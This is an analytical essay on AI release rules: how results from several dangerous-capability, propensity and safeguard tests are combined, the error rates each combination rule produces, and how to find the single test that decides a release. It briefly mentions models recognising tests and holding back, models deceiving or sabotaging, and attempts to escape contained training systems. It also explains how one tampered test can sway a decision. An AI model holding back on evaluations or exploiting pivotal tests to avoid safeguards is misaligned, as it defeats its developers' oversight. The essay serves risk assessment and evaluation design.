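# Release rules with several safety tests, and how one test can decide the outcome

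## How an AI release decision is put together

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. A *release rule* is the full procedure a company uses to decide, based on test results, safeguards and approvals, whether to release, restrict or withhold a model. A *sub-test* is any evaluation whose result feeds into that decision. Most release rules use many sub-tests, but the decision often doesn't depend on all of them. The way a company combines the results can let one sub-test determine the decision while the others make no difference.

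### The 2019 debate rules

Eligibility rules outside AI have the same property. In autumn 2019 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, used two measures, donors and polls, to decide which presidential candidates could join its televised debates. For September, The Washington Times (2019) reported, a candidate needed 130,000 individual donors, with at least 400 in each of 20 states, and at least 2% support in four approved polls published between 28 June and 28 August. The DNC kept those levels for October and then raised them. Fortune (2019) gave the November conditions as 165,000 donors and 3% in four approved polls, and the December ones as 200,000 donors and 4% in four. (In both months a candidate could instead offer two stronger results from early-voting states: 5% in November, 6% in December.)

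Tulsi Gabbard, then a congresswoman from Hawaii, had enough donors to qualify for the September debate but was two polls short, Peterson and Gomez reported on 23 August in *Tulsi Gabbard’s campaign wants the DNC to change debate qualifying poll requirements* (2019). Her campaign objected in *Tulsi Gabbard's Campaign Calls On the DNC to Ensure Transparency* (2019) that the DNC had approved sixteen polling organisations without publishing its criteria for choosing them. The campaign counted 26 polls since late June that put her at 2% or more, only two of them on the approved list. It wrote that she had "exceeded" 2%, but 21 of the 26 results it lists are exactly 2%. It also complained that approved pollsters had published only four polls since the second debate, compared with fourteen in the month after the first.

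Those figures come from an interested party. But the complaint reflects a real feature of the rule, whether or not the DNC chose its pollsters well. Once Gabbard had passed 130,000 donors, neither more donors nor good results from unapproved pollsters could help her qualify. The outcome depended on a handful of approved polls, and her results in those were right around the 2% threshold, which is ten people in a poll of 500.

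Tulsi Gabbard missed the September debate. On 24 September, a Monmouth University poll put her at 2%. It was her fourth approved poll, according to the Washington Examiner's *DNC plans to limit debate stage curbed as Tulsi Gabbard qualifies* (2019). The October debate had the same standards as September's, so that one result qualified her for it.

### From a test to a release

An AI release decision has several steps. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone break into computer systems. Its testers run a sub-test of 50 hacking exercises, and the model solves 31, or 62%. The developer's cut-off is 60%, and it treats any score at or above that as a warning, so this result points to danger.

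Next, the developer considers the score with its other evidence, which might include a second set of exercises and the opinions of security experts, and decides whether the model has reached the *capability threshold* for the risk area as a whole. This threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. If the model has reached it, the developer has to build those safeguards, someone has to judge that they are sufficient, and someone has to approve the release.

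Versions of this chain are common in the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among their shared components. The policies differ in terminology and in how much they specify in advance, but the chain is recognisable at each of the four companies below.

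Google describes the early steps most explicitly. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers run "early warning evaluations" and compare the evidence with an "alert threshold", which Google sets to leave a safety buffer before the capability threshold. An alert starts an investigation but doesn't establish that the model has reached the capability threshold. Staff, with outside experts where needed, work out how close the model is to that threshold. If they conclude that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, one option is to adjust the alert threshold.

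How a finding emerges from scores was visible at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that recent internal evaluations of its model Astra, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. On 1 September, after further tests, it went further in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*: it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and so needed stronger safeguards. The August conclusion is the more interesting one for present purposes, because OpenAI acted on a failure to show that the model was safe rather than on a demonstration that it was dangerous. (Both findings fall under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,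 reported in August that a rewrite was under way.)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) is the clearest source on the link between a threshold and its safeguards, which it lists side by side in a table. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's plan for such models includes classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), access controls for the trusted users it exempts from that screening, and rewards for people who find ways around the protections.

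*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) announced the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under this version, two named officers rate a model's risk before safeguards as "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". A model rated "high" can be released only if safeguards reduce its remaining risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. One of the two officers then approves the deployment or sends the model back for more tests or safeguards.

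A model that crosses a risk threshold may still be released. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously committed not to release any model above "medium" risk, but changed this policy in April 2025 so that it could consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that those steps "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

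The other branch of the fork is much shorter. If a model reaches none of Google's levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for deployment. Meta likewise considers a "moderate or lower" model safe for broad deployment without safeguards aimed specifically at the catastrophic threats in its framework. A finding that a model is below a capability threshold, so that the stronger safeguards are not necessary, is a *rule-out*, and it skips most of the chain. This makes the two possible mistakes very unequal. A false alarm costs time and money, but people will look at the model again and have a chance to notice the error. After a false rule-out nobody has to look again before release. (Google does monitor models after release, which may catch some of these errors, though later than one would like.)

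People still make the final decision on whether to release a model, and they can refuse. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it could meet its safety standards. The Straits Times reported on 30 November that Anthropic had recently paused general release of new frontier models (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

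### Three kinds of test

The hacking exercises in the invented example are a *dangerous-capability test*, which evaluators use to find out what a model could do if somebody tried hard to make it do harm. For this purpose, Meta typically tests a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. For the same purpose, Google tries to give the model suitable tools and computing time. *Elicitation* is the general name for using prompts, tools, attempts and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. A high score is good evidence that the ability exists, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may not have tried hard enough.

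Tests of a model's behaviour, which developers often call propensity evaluations, measure what the model tends to do when left to itself, such as whether it deceives its users or sabotages work. Anthropic treats evidence about ability and inclination separately in its recommendations on sabotage. A developer may offer evidence that its models are unable to commit irreversible sabotage, that they are not inclined to deceive and manipulate, or some combination of these with monitoring and restrictions.

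A model's behaviour can strongly influence a release decision on its own. Google has a level for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their own situation that it cannot rule out their seriously undermining human control. Even at that level, Google can accept the misalignment risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities needed to undermine control. But good behaviour in a test is useful only if it carries over to real use. Meta's list of ways people could lose control of AI includes cases where performance in tests consistently fails to predict behaviour in deployment.

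*Safeguard tests* are attacks on the protections around a model. Testers try to get the finished product to give forbidden help, or try to get past the barriers that contain a model during training. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its own strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its sealed training systems. A good result is evidence that the protections work, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model would be without them. That matters if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because the thief can run the model without the developer's screening programs.

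So none of the three can replace the others, and how much a developer relies on each changes as a model moves toward release. OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring while a model is in training and its behaviour is still uncertain. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

### Why "pass" is a bad word

"Passing" a test can mean opposite things in AI safety. A model that passes a hacking exam has shown that it can hack, and Anthropic's policy refers to evaluations that determine whether "risk thresholds have been passed", where passing is the bad outcome. When a developer announces that its model has passed its safety tests, passing is the good outcome. Safeguard tests add to the confusion because the protections pass or fail, and the model may be either helping them or trying to defeat them.

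To avoid this confusion, we say that a sub-test *flags* when its result points to danger and *clears* when it does not. Google already uses "flag" in roughly this way for its alert thresholds. A hacking test flags when the model solves too many exercises, a behaviour test when the model deceives too often, and a safeguard test when too many attacks get through. Neither word describes a finding about the model as a whole. A developer may investigate a flag and decide that the model is below the threshold. A clear means only that one test, run in one particular way, gave no sign of danger.

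### Mattering, deciding and being easy to influence

Three different claims about a sub-test are easy to run together.

The weakest claim is that the test *matters*, meaning its result has some part in the decision. The donor count mattered in 2019 because nobody could join a debate without enough donors.

A stronger claim is that the test *decides* the outcome, or is *pivotal*, meaning that reversing its result while keeping all the others the same would reverse the outcome. In August 2019 Gabbard's donor count was not pivotal, because she would have been out with or without it. By late September she had four polls, and her donor count was pivotal because she would have been out without it. Her donor count had been sufficient all along, but her polling had changed. Whether a test is pivotal therefore depends on the other results as well as the rule, and can't be judged from how important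 the test looks.

The third claim is that the test is *easy to influence*, meaning that someone with a stake in the outcome can change the result without changing what the test is meant to measure. Whether this is true depends on who is trying. A political campaign can raise its donor count by advertising for one-dollar gifts, without becoming much more popular, but it will find polls harder to move. The DNC could change a candidate's chances by choosing which polls counted.

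AI developers have a similar freedom. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations that it applies to every model, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable because the science is young and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But the company that wants to release the model also has a large say in which tests count.

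Any one of these properties is tolerable by itself. Tests can affect decisions only if some test can be pivotal, and a test that is easy to influence does little harm when the other results settle the decision. The problem arises when one test has all three properties. In the invented example, the model solved 31 of 50 exercises. If it had solved 29, the score would have been 58% and the test would have cleared. If the other evidence was evenly balanced, those two exercises could decide whether the model is released with the stronger safeguards, and the developer chooses how many attempts the model gets at each exercise.

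## Ways of combining several test results into one decision

A developer that runs three tests for the same danger gets three results and needs one finding. Suppose two tests indicate that the model is dangerous and one indicates that it isn't. One company might treat the model as dangerous while another releases it without stronger safeguards, and both could be following their own rules correctly. Most release rules combine results in one of six basic ways, or in some mixture of them.

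To compare the six, suppose a developer puts each new model through three tests of hacking ability. Each test flags 90% of the models that are above the capability threshold and 10% of those below it. The tests are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely. A *miss* is a dangerous model that the rule exempts (a false rule-out), and a *false alarm* is a safe model that the rule counts as dangerous. Any one of these tests, used alone, would miss 10% of the dangerous models and give false alarms on 10% of the safe ones.

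### Counting flags

Under an *all-must-flag rule*, a model counts as dangerous only if every sub-test flags it. The chance that all three sub-tests flag a dangerous model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the rule misses 27.1% of dangerous models. The chance that all three wrongly flag a safe model is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the rule raises false alarms on 0.1% of safe models.

An *any-flag rule* counts a model as dangerous if at least one sub-test flags it. A dangerous model is missed only if all three sub-tests clear it, which happens 0.1% of the time. But 27.1% of safe models receive at least one wrong flag and are counted as dangerous. These figures are the same as before with the two errors swapped, because in this example each sub-test makes both errors at the same rate.

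Both rules are extreme cases of a *k-of-n rule*, which counts a model as dangerous if at least k of n sub-tests flag it. With k = 2 and n = 3, the rule catches a dangerous model when all three tests flag it (72.9%) or exactly two do (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 24.3%). It therefore catches 97.2% of dangerous models and misses 2.8%. By the same calculation, it wrongly flags 2.8% of safe models.

The 2-of-3 rule is the strongest reason to run several tests, because it reduces both errors well below the 10% of a single test. The two extreme rules, 1-of-3 and 3-of-3, each almost eliminate one error but nearly triple the other.

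### How a demanding rule turns out lenient

Suppose a policy treats a model as dangerous only if it can find software flaws, write working attacks and carry an intrusion through to the end. This rule demands a lot of evidence of danger, which makes it lenient towards models, because failing at any one of the three tasks is enough to exempt a model.

The logic is De Morgan's law, which carries the name of the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. To deny "A and B and C" is to assert "not A, or not B, or not C". Writing F₁, F₂ and F₃ for "test 1 flags" and so on:

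not (F₁ and F₂ and F₃) = (not F₁) or (not F₂) or (not F₃)

"Dangerous only if all tests flag" and "exempt if any one test clears" are the same rule. OpenAI's three-test rule for High cyber capability follows this pattern. Likewise, "dangerous if any test flags" means "exempt only if all tests clear". In general, a k-of-n rule, which treats a model as dangerous if at least k of n tests flag it, exempts the model once n − k + 1 tests have cleared it. With three tests, that is one test if all three must flag, two if two must flag, and all three if one flag is enough.

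Adding tests to an all-must-flag rule therefore makes it more lenient. With ten tests as good as the three in the example, the rule would miss 65.1% of dangerous models, more than twice as many as with three, even though a policy document listing ten required tests would look more thorough.

### Averages, sequences and judgment

The rules so far ignore how high a model scored. A *compensatory rule* adds or averages the scores, so a good result on one test can offset a bad one on another. For example, if the cut-off is an average of 60 out of 100, a model that scores 95, 50 and 30 averages 58.3, and the rule exempts it despite the score of 95.

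But averaging the scores can produce fewer errors than counting flags. If measured scores scatter around a model's true level in a bell curve, just widely enough to reproduce each test's 90% and 10% rates, averaging the three scores gives 1.3% misses and 1.3% false alarms, less than half the error rates of the 2-of-3 rule. Counting flags loses information because it treats a score just over the cut-off the same as one far above it.

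The advantage disappears when one weakness is serious enough to outweigh the other scores. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) rates possible AI audits on three aspects and compares five ways of combining the ratings. Audits with a zero on one aspect offered 1.3% assurance against the worst class of fault, compared with 30.7% for the rest, yet averaging let their other ratings make up for the zero. Taking the lowest rating or multiplying the ratings avoided this problem.

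Another remedy is a *veto*, a condition that can stop a release regardless of the other results. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release rule with vetoes for systems that look up documents before answering. Each measure has one of three roles. Failing a "block" measure stops the release, failing a "review" measure sends the case to a person, and "observe" measures appear in the report but don't affect the decision. Some critical failures, such as leaking personal data, block a release whatever the measure's role.

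The same rule handles missing evidence sensibly, allowing it to lead to human review or a finding that the case can't be evaluated, but never to a release. But under a carelessly worded rule that requires every test to flag, a test that crashed or that nobody had time to run counts as not flagging, so the model is exempt.

In an *ordered rule*, a later test runs only if an earlier one flags the model. If a model counts as dangerous only when the last test flags it too, the outcome is the same as under all-must-flag, with the same 27.1% of dangerous models missed. However, the ordered rule uses fewer tests. In the example, a safe model needs 1.11 on average instead of three, because the first test usually clears it. The drawback is that when the first test wrongly clears a dangerous model, the other two never run, so nobody sees results that might have raised a doubt.

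The usual precaution is to make the first test oversensitive. If the developer lowers its cut-off so that it flags 99% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, misses fall to 19.8% while false alarms rise only to 0.4%, since the later tests weed out most of the extra flags. Google's alert thresholds, with their safety buffer, apply the same idea. (A developer can also run the sequence the other way, testing further only after a clear result and stopping at the first flag. That is an any-flag rule in a cheaper form.)

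Finally, the developer may rely on *expert judgment over the whole*, in which people consider all the results and whatever else they know, then decide without a formula. They can notice things that no formula allows for, such as a model that left half the exercises unfinished because its tools were broken. But calculating the error rate of such judgments requires a record of past ones and how they turned out. The experts may also be applying one of the other rules without saying so. For example, if they always exempt a model when they find one reassuring result, they are using an all-must-flag rule.

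Developers also have to use judgment when weighing risks from different areas together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that, under their frameworks, developers tend to decide whether to accept each risk separately, and that criteria for accepting several risks together are often absent or implicit. A model just below the thresholds for both hacking and biological weapons may therefore pass both rules without anyone having to consider the two results together.

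### When the tests fail together

All these figures depend on the tests being independent, and the any-flag rule owes its tiny miss rate to that assumption more than the others do. Suppose that 5% of the time a single fault silences all three tests. Perhaps the testers gave the model the wrong tools, or the model recognised the tests and held back. An any-flag rule then misses every dangerous model in that 5%, plus 0.1% of those in the remaining 95%:

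0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

That is about fifty times the original figure. Adding more tests can't help, because the fault disables them too, so even with ten tests the rule would miss 5%.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure* and have long had to allow for it in backup equipment. If ten pumps each fail 1% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in 10²⁰. But if one in a hundred of each pump's failures comes from a cause that stops all ten, the chance rises to about one in 10,000.

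A shared fault can weaken the tests without disabling them. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models voting with a shared failure that occurs with probability q. Each voter errs at rate r when the failure is present and at rate p when it is absent. With n tests in place of voters, an any-flag rule misses a share q·rⁿ + (1 − q)·pⁿ of dangerous models. If the fault has a 5% chance of occurring and leaves each test with a 50% chance of catching a dangerous model, the rule misses 0.7% of dangerous models. That is much lower than the 5.1% missed when the fault disables every test, but still seven times the figure for independent tests.

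The fault also makes a unanimous result much weaker evidence. Without the fault, three clear results are 729 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the fault affects safe and dangerous models equally often, that ratio falls to about 15.

To check whether 5% is a realistic size for such a fault, we can look at how often AI models acting as judges make the same errors. This related problem offers the best measurements of shared error, because researchers know the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected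 if their errors were independent.

Kohli summarises the loss as an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Three would be equivalent to 1.7, and adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6.

Choosing more accurate judges may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the high-accuracy frontier models had an average error correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, even across different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Again, more accurate models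 had more correlated errors.

These numbers describe judges, so a developer can't simply apply them to tests of dangerous ability. They do apply when similar AI judges grade several of a model's tests. The correlation between capability tests may well be at least as large, because three tests of one model always share the model and often share testers, tools and limits on computing time.

Correlation between the tests' mistakes raises the miss rate of the any-flag rule but can lower that of the all-must-flag rule. In the calculation above, the shared fault added to each test's ordinary mistakes. Suppose instead that each test still catches 90% of dangerous models overall, and that the shared fault accounts for half of its 10% misses. The any-flag rule again misses about 5%, but the all-must-flag rule's misses fall from 27.1% to 19.2%, because when the tests miss the same models, fewer models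 are missed by at least one test.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove the general result behind this. They study committees that accept or reject proposals, so "accept only if all approve" corresponds to an any-flag rule on danger, and "accept if one approves" corresponds to an all-must-flag rule. Correlated errors weaken the particular protection each rule gives, because the unanimous committee accepts more bad proposals and the permissive one accepts fewer good ones. As correlation approaches 1, every rule gives the result of a single judge, so three safety tests that always err together are equivalent to one test, whatever the choice of k.

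### Three tests of one danger, or three dangers with one test each

The example also assumes that all three tests measure the same ability, but safety tests often measure different ones. One test might cover attacks on websites, another attacks on industrial equipment, and a third password theft. A model that excels at only one of these may still be dangerous.

Suppose a model is dangerous only in the way the first test measures. That test flags it 90% of the time, and each of the other two flags it by mistake 10% of the time. An any-flag rule misses the model if all three tests clear it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1%. A 2-of-3 rule catches it only if at least one of the other two tests flags it by mistake, so the rule misses it 82.8% of the time. An all-must-flag rule catches it only if both of them do, and misses it 99.1% of the time.

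| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Misses with a 5% shared fault | Misses when only one test covers the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-must-flag | 27.1% | 0.1% | 30.7% | 99.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% | 82.8% |
| Average of scores | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 77.0% |
| Any-flag | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 8.1% |

The last column changes the ranking of the rules less than it changes how acceptable they look. The 2-of-3 rule and the average seemed like good compromises when all three tests measured the same danger, but they are nearly useless when each test measures a different one.

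Statisticians worked out the case of separate requirements long ago, for ordinary goods. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1980) considered a buyer of upholstery fabric, which must meet standards for strength, colour-fastness and fire resistance, among others. The buyer tests each property separately and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians now call this an *intersection-union test*. Berger suspected that such a simple method was not new, but had not found it in the literature.

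Berger proved that if each test wrongly passes a substandard property at most, say, 10% of the time, then the whole procedure wrongly accepts substandard fabric at most 10% of the time. This is because substandard fabric has at least one substandard property, and it must pass the test for that property to be accepted, which happens at most 10% of the time. The result holds even if the tests are not independent. The worst case is fabric that just fails one standard and is excellent in every other respect, since no other test is likely to reject it.

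For a developer, the equivalent is to release without the stronger safeguards only if every test clears, which is the any-flag rule. Berger's guarantee is much weaker than the 0.1% in the first column of the table, but it still holds when the tests' errors are correlated or when only one test covers a danger. It requires a test for every danger, with a known limit on how often that test misses.

All-must-flag is the logically correct rule only when the danger requires every ability tested. If an attack needs a model that can find a flaw, exploit it and remain hidden, a model that can't remain hidden is not dangerous in this way. Even then, the rule misses 27.1% of models that have all three abilities, because the tests are imperfect.

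### Drug trials

Drug regulators are familiar with this loss. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs can be sold in the United States, expects drugs for some illnesses to work on more than one symptom. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calls such outcomes *co-primary endpoints*. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints, its chance of detecting both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

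The FDA's solution is to make the trial large enough to have about a 90% chance of detecting an effect on each endpoint, which brings the chance of detecting both back above 80%. It doesn't accept relaxing the statistical standard for each endpoint to make up for the loss, and it advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints. Similarly, to catch 90% of dangerous models under an all-must-flag rule with three independent tests, a developer would need each test to catch 96.5%.

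The two rules have the same structure, but failing a test has opposite consequences. The FDA's rule is strict because it requires proof on every endpoint that a drug works, and a drug that falls short on one endpoint stays off the market. An all-must-flag rule requires the same kind of proof that a model is dangerous, so a model that falls short on one dangerous-capability test is released without the stronger safeguards.

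When success on any one endpoint is enough, the FDA worries about wrongly finding a benefit. A trial normally has a 2.5% chance of making this mistake on a single endpoint. The chance of making it at least once rises to about 7% with three independent endpoints and about 22% with ten, so the FDA expects a correction. A developer using an any-flag rule could likewise reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off on each test, but it would then miss more of the dangerous models.

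Trials also use the more complicated combinations. One scoring system for rheumatoid arthritis counts a patient as improved if they improve on two required measures and on at least three of five others. The FDA warns that when several outcomes are merged into one measure, a favourable total can hide harm on the most serious component, and it wants the components always examined separately.

### Pass marks

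Universities choose between the same rules when they decide which students pass the year. A *conjunctive* rule requires a student to pass every examination, while a compensatory rule requires only a sufficient average. For selecting pupils for gifted programmes, McBee, Peters and Waterman compared the "and", "or" and "mean" rules, which correspond to the all-must-flag, any-flag and compensatory rules.

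Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, measured the difference by simulation. She based her simulated students on results from first-year psychology students in Rotterdam, and varied the number of examinations, their reliability, how closely they were related, and how many resits students could take. She generated 500 sets of 2,000 students for each of the 144 combinations. Because she had created the students, she knew their true ability as well as their examination results.

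With a required grade of 6 out of 10, the conjunctive rule wrongly failed 37% of qualified students on average, and the compensatory rule 3%. The conjunctive rule wrongly passed 14% of unqualified students, and the compensatory rule 55%. A mixed rule, which required an average of 6 and no grade below 4, wrongly failed 12% of qualified students and wrongly passed 41% of unqualified ones. Students counted as "qualified" if their true scores would satisfy the rule in question, so the groups differ slightly between rules. Allowing more resits reduced wrongful fails and increased wrongful passes.

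In a test of hacking ability, a model that passes counts as dangerous. The conjunctive rule would therefore count a model as dangerous only if every test flagged it, and the 37% of students wrongly failed under that rule correspond to dangerous models that it would miss.

Yocarini also reports a 1962 result by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who showed that requiring a passing score on every test is not optimal, even when a student truly needs to reach the standard in every subject. Test scores contain error, and a high score in one subject is some evidence that a narrow failure in another was bad luck. For the attack that needs three abilities, a developer may therefore be wrong to exempt a model that falls one exercise short on a single test, even if a dangerous model must have all three.

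### Few models, each tested once

An AI developer has far fewer cases to work with than researchers in these fields. It has only a handful of models, and usually can't be sure which of them were dangerous, even afterwards. By contrast, Yocarini could simulate thousands of students, Li and Hai estimated their error rates from 174,384 votes on questions with known answers, and a drug trial can recruit more patients.

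Even the 90% in the example would be hard to establish. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a test catches at least 90% of dangerous models, a developer would need to try it on 29 models known to be dangerous and have it flag every one. Showing directly that an any-flag rule misses no more than 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 such models. Developers have far fewer than these, so a statement such as "this test catches 90%" is an expert's estimate rather than a measured frequency.

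Repeating the same test doesn't make up for a lack of models. When Li and Hai asked the same AI judge the same question several times, the typical correlation between its errors was almost perfect, and taking the majority of three answers gave almost no improvement. A developer can repeat a hacking test to measure how much the score varies by chance, but any error caused by the wrong tools will recur in every repetition.

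If all three tests flag a model, then at least two do, and if at least two do, then at least one does. So with the same tests and cut-offs, the all-must-flag rule misses at least as many dangerous models as the 2-of-3 rule, which misses at least as many as the any-flag rule. This follows from the rules themselves and needs no data, so it holds however good or bad the tests are and however closely their errors are related.

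A developer that trusts its estimate of each test's miss rate can calculate limits on the combined miss rate without knowing how the tests' errors are related. If each of three tests misses 10% of dangerous models, an any-flag rule misses between 0% and 10%, a 2-of-3 rule between 0% and 15%, and an all-must-flag rule between 10% and 30%. When the three tests always miss the same models, any-flag and all-must-flag both miss 10%, which is the worst case for any-flag and the best case for all-must-flag.

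## How to find the test that decides

Error rates describe how a rule performs over many models. A developer also needs to know which test decides the outcome for the model it is about to release, and the weights in its policy are a poor guide to that.

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf used the county board of Nassau County, New York, as an example of how members can have votes but no influence on the result. By his account, its six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needed 16 of the 30 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could reach 16, while one of those three plus all three of the others had at most 14. So the three members with the fewest votes could never change a result.

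Banzhaf had misread the rules, which required 19 votes. With that cut-off, every member has some influence, and the member with three votes can change the result as often as the member with seven, in 9 of the 32 ways the other five can vote. The weights are the same in both versions, so the change in influence comes entirely from the cut-off.

### Reversing one result at a time

To find out whether a sub-test is pivotal, take the actual results, flip that one and see whether the finding changes.

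Suppose tests A and B flag a model and test C clears it. Under an all-must-flag rule, the model is exempt and only C is pivotal. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the model counts as dangerous, and A and B are pivotal but C is not. Under an any-flag rule, the model also counts as dangerous, but no test is pivotal because either A or B alone is enough for that result.

In that last case, someone who flips results one at a time would conclude that nothing decided the outcome, although A and B together did. The same thing happens under an all-must-flag rule when B and C both clear, and the mistake matters more there because the model is exempt. If B and C cleared because of the same broken tool, one repair could reverse both results. So when no single test is pivotal, it's worth flipping pairs, starting with the tests most likely to share a fault.

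### Before the results are in

Someone who is still writing the rule, or deciding which test deserves the most care, has no results to flip, but can estimate how likely each test is to be pivotal.

Banzhaf's method was to count. The *Banzhaf index* of a test is the share of all possible combinations of the other results in which that test is pivotal. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*, write it as an average:

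Bᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [f(T with i) − f(T)]

n is the number of tests, and T runs over every subset of the other tests. For any set of tests, f is 1 if the model counts as dangerous under the rule when exactly those tests flag, and 0 otherwise. With three tests, the other two can give four combinations of results. Under an all-must-flag rule, C is pivotal only when A and B both flag, so its index is 1/4, and by symmetry so are A's and B's. The any-flag rule also gives each test 1/4. A 2-of-3 rule gives each test 1/2, because a test is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four combinations.

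This treats all combinations of test results as equally likely, but a developer usually knows that some are more likely than others. If its previous model solved nearly every exercise in test A, its next one will almost certainly trigger a flag on that test too.

Reliability engineers face the same problem with machines whose parts fail at different rates. Their standard tool is *Birnbaum importance*: the probability that the machine works if a given part works, minus the probability that it works if that part has failed. Hellmich (2016), in *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures*, recommends it for choosing which parts to spend money on when the aim is a more reliable machine. For a release rule it becomes

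Iᵢ = P(dangerous finding if test i flags) − P(dangerous finding if test i clears)

When the tests are independent, this is the probability that test i is pivotal. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power in the same way. According to *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024), Birnbaum separated measures that use only a part's position in the system from those that also use the parts' reliability. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) points out that his position-only measure is identical to the Banzhaf index.

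Now suppose that A flags with probability 0.98, B with probability 0.95 and C with probability 0.50, independently, under an all-must-flag rule. If any test clears, the model is exempt, so the second term is always zero. The first term is the chance that the other two tests both flag:

- A: 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475
- B: 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49
- C: 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931

The three tests have the same Banzhaf index. With these probabilities, though, C is about twice as likely to be pivotal as either A or B. If the developer dropped A and B and relied on C alone, the final finding would be the same about 97% of the time.

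The same three tests look very different under the other rules:

| Measure | Test A (0.98) | Test B (0.95) | Test C (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf, all-must-flag | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Birnbaum, all-must-flag | 0.475 | 0.49 | 0.931 |
| Birnbaum, 2-of-3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.068 |
| Birnbaum, any-flag | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Under the 2-of-3 rule, test C is almost irrelevant because A and B will nearly always agree. Under the any-flag rule, no single test has much influence, because the model will almost certainly count as dangerous whatever that test's result.

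A test's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on that test's own probability of flagging or clearing. A's importance of 0.475 means that a clear from A would change the finding nearly half the time, but A clears only 2% of models. To find which test's result is most closely associated with the outcome, Hellmich uses the covariance between the two, which is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the test's chance of flagging and its chance of clearing. Under an all-must-flag rule, each test's share of the total covariance equals its chance of clearing divided by the sum of all the tests' chances of clearing. With chances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.50, the shares are 3.5%, 8.8% and 87.7%.

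The covariance is useful for explaining past decisions. Birnbaum importance is the better choice if somebody might tamper with a test, because tampering changes the test's own probability of clearing, which Birnbaum importance leaves out. By that measure, A is still a serious target, even though it almost never clears by itself.

### Saturation moves the decision

A developer should expect probabilities like 0.98 and 0.95 as its models improve. Suppose each test was as likely to flag as to clear when the developer wrote its all-must-flag rule, so each had an importance of 0.25. A generation later, A flags with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.7, while C stays at 0.5. C's importance is now 0.56, compared with 0.35 for A and 0.40 for B. Another generation later, with the rule unchanged, the figures are those in the table, and C's importance is 0.931.

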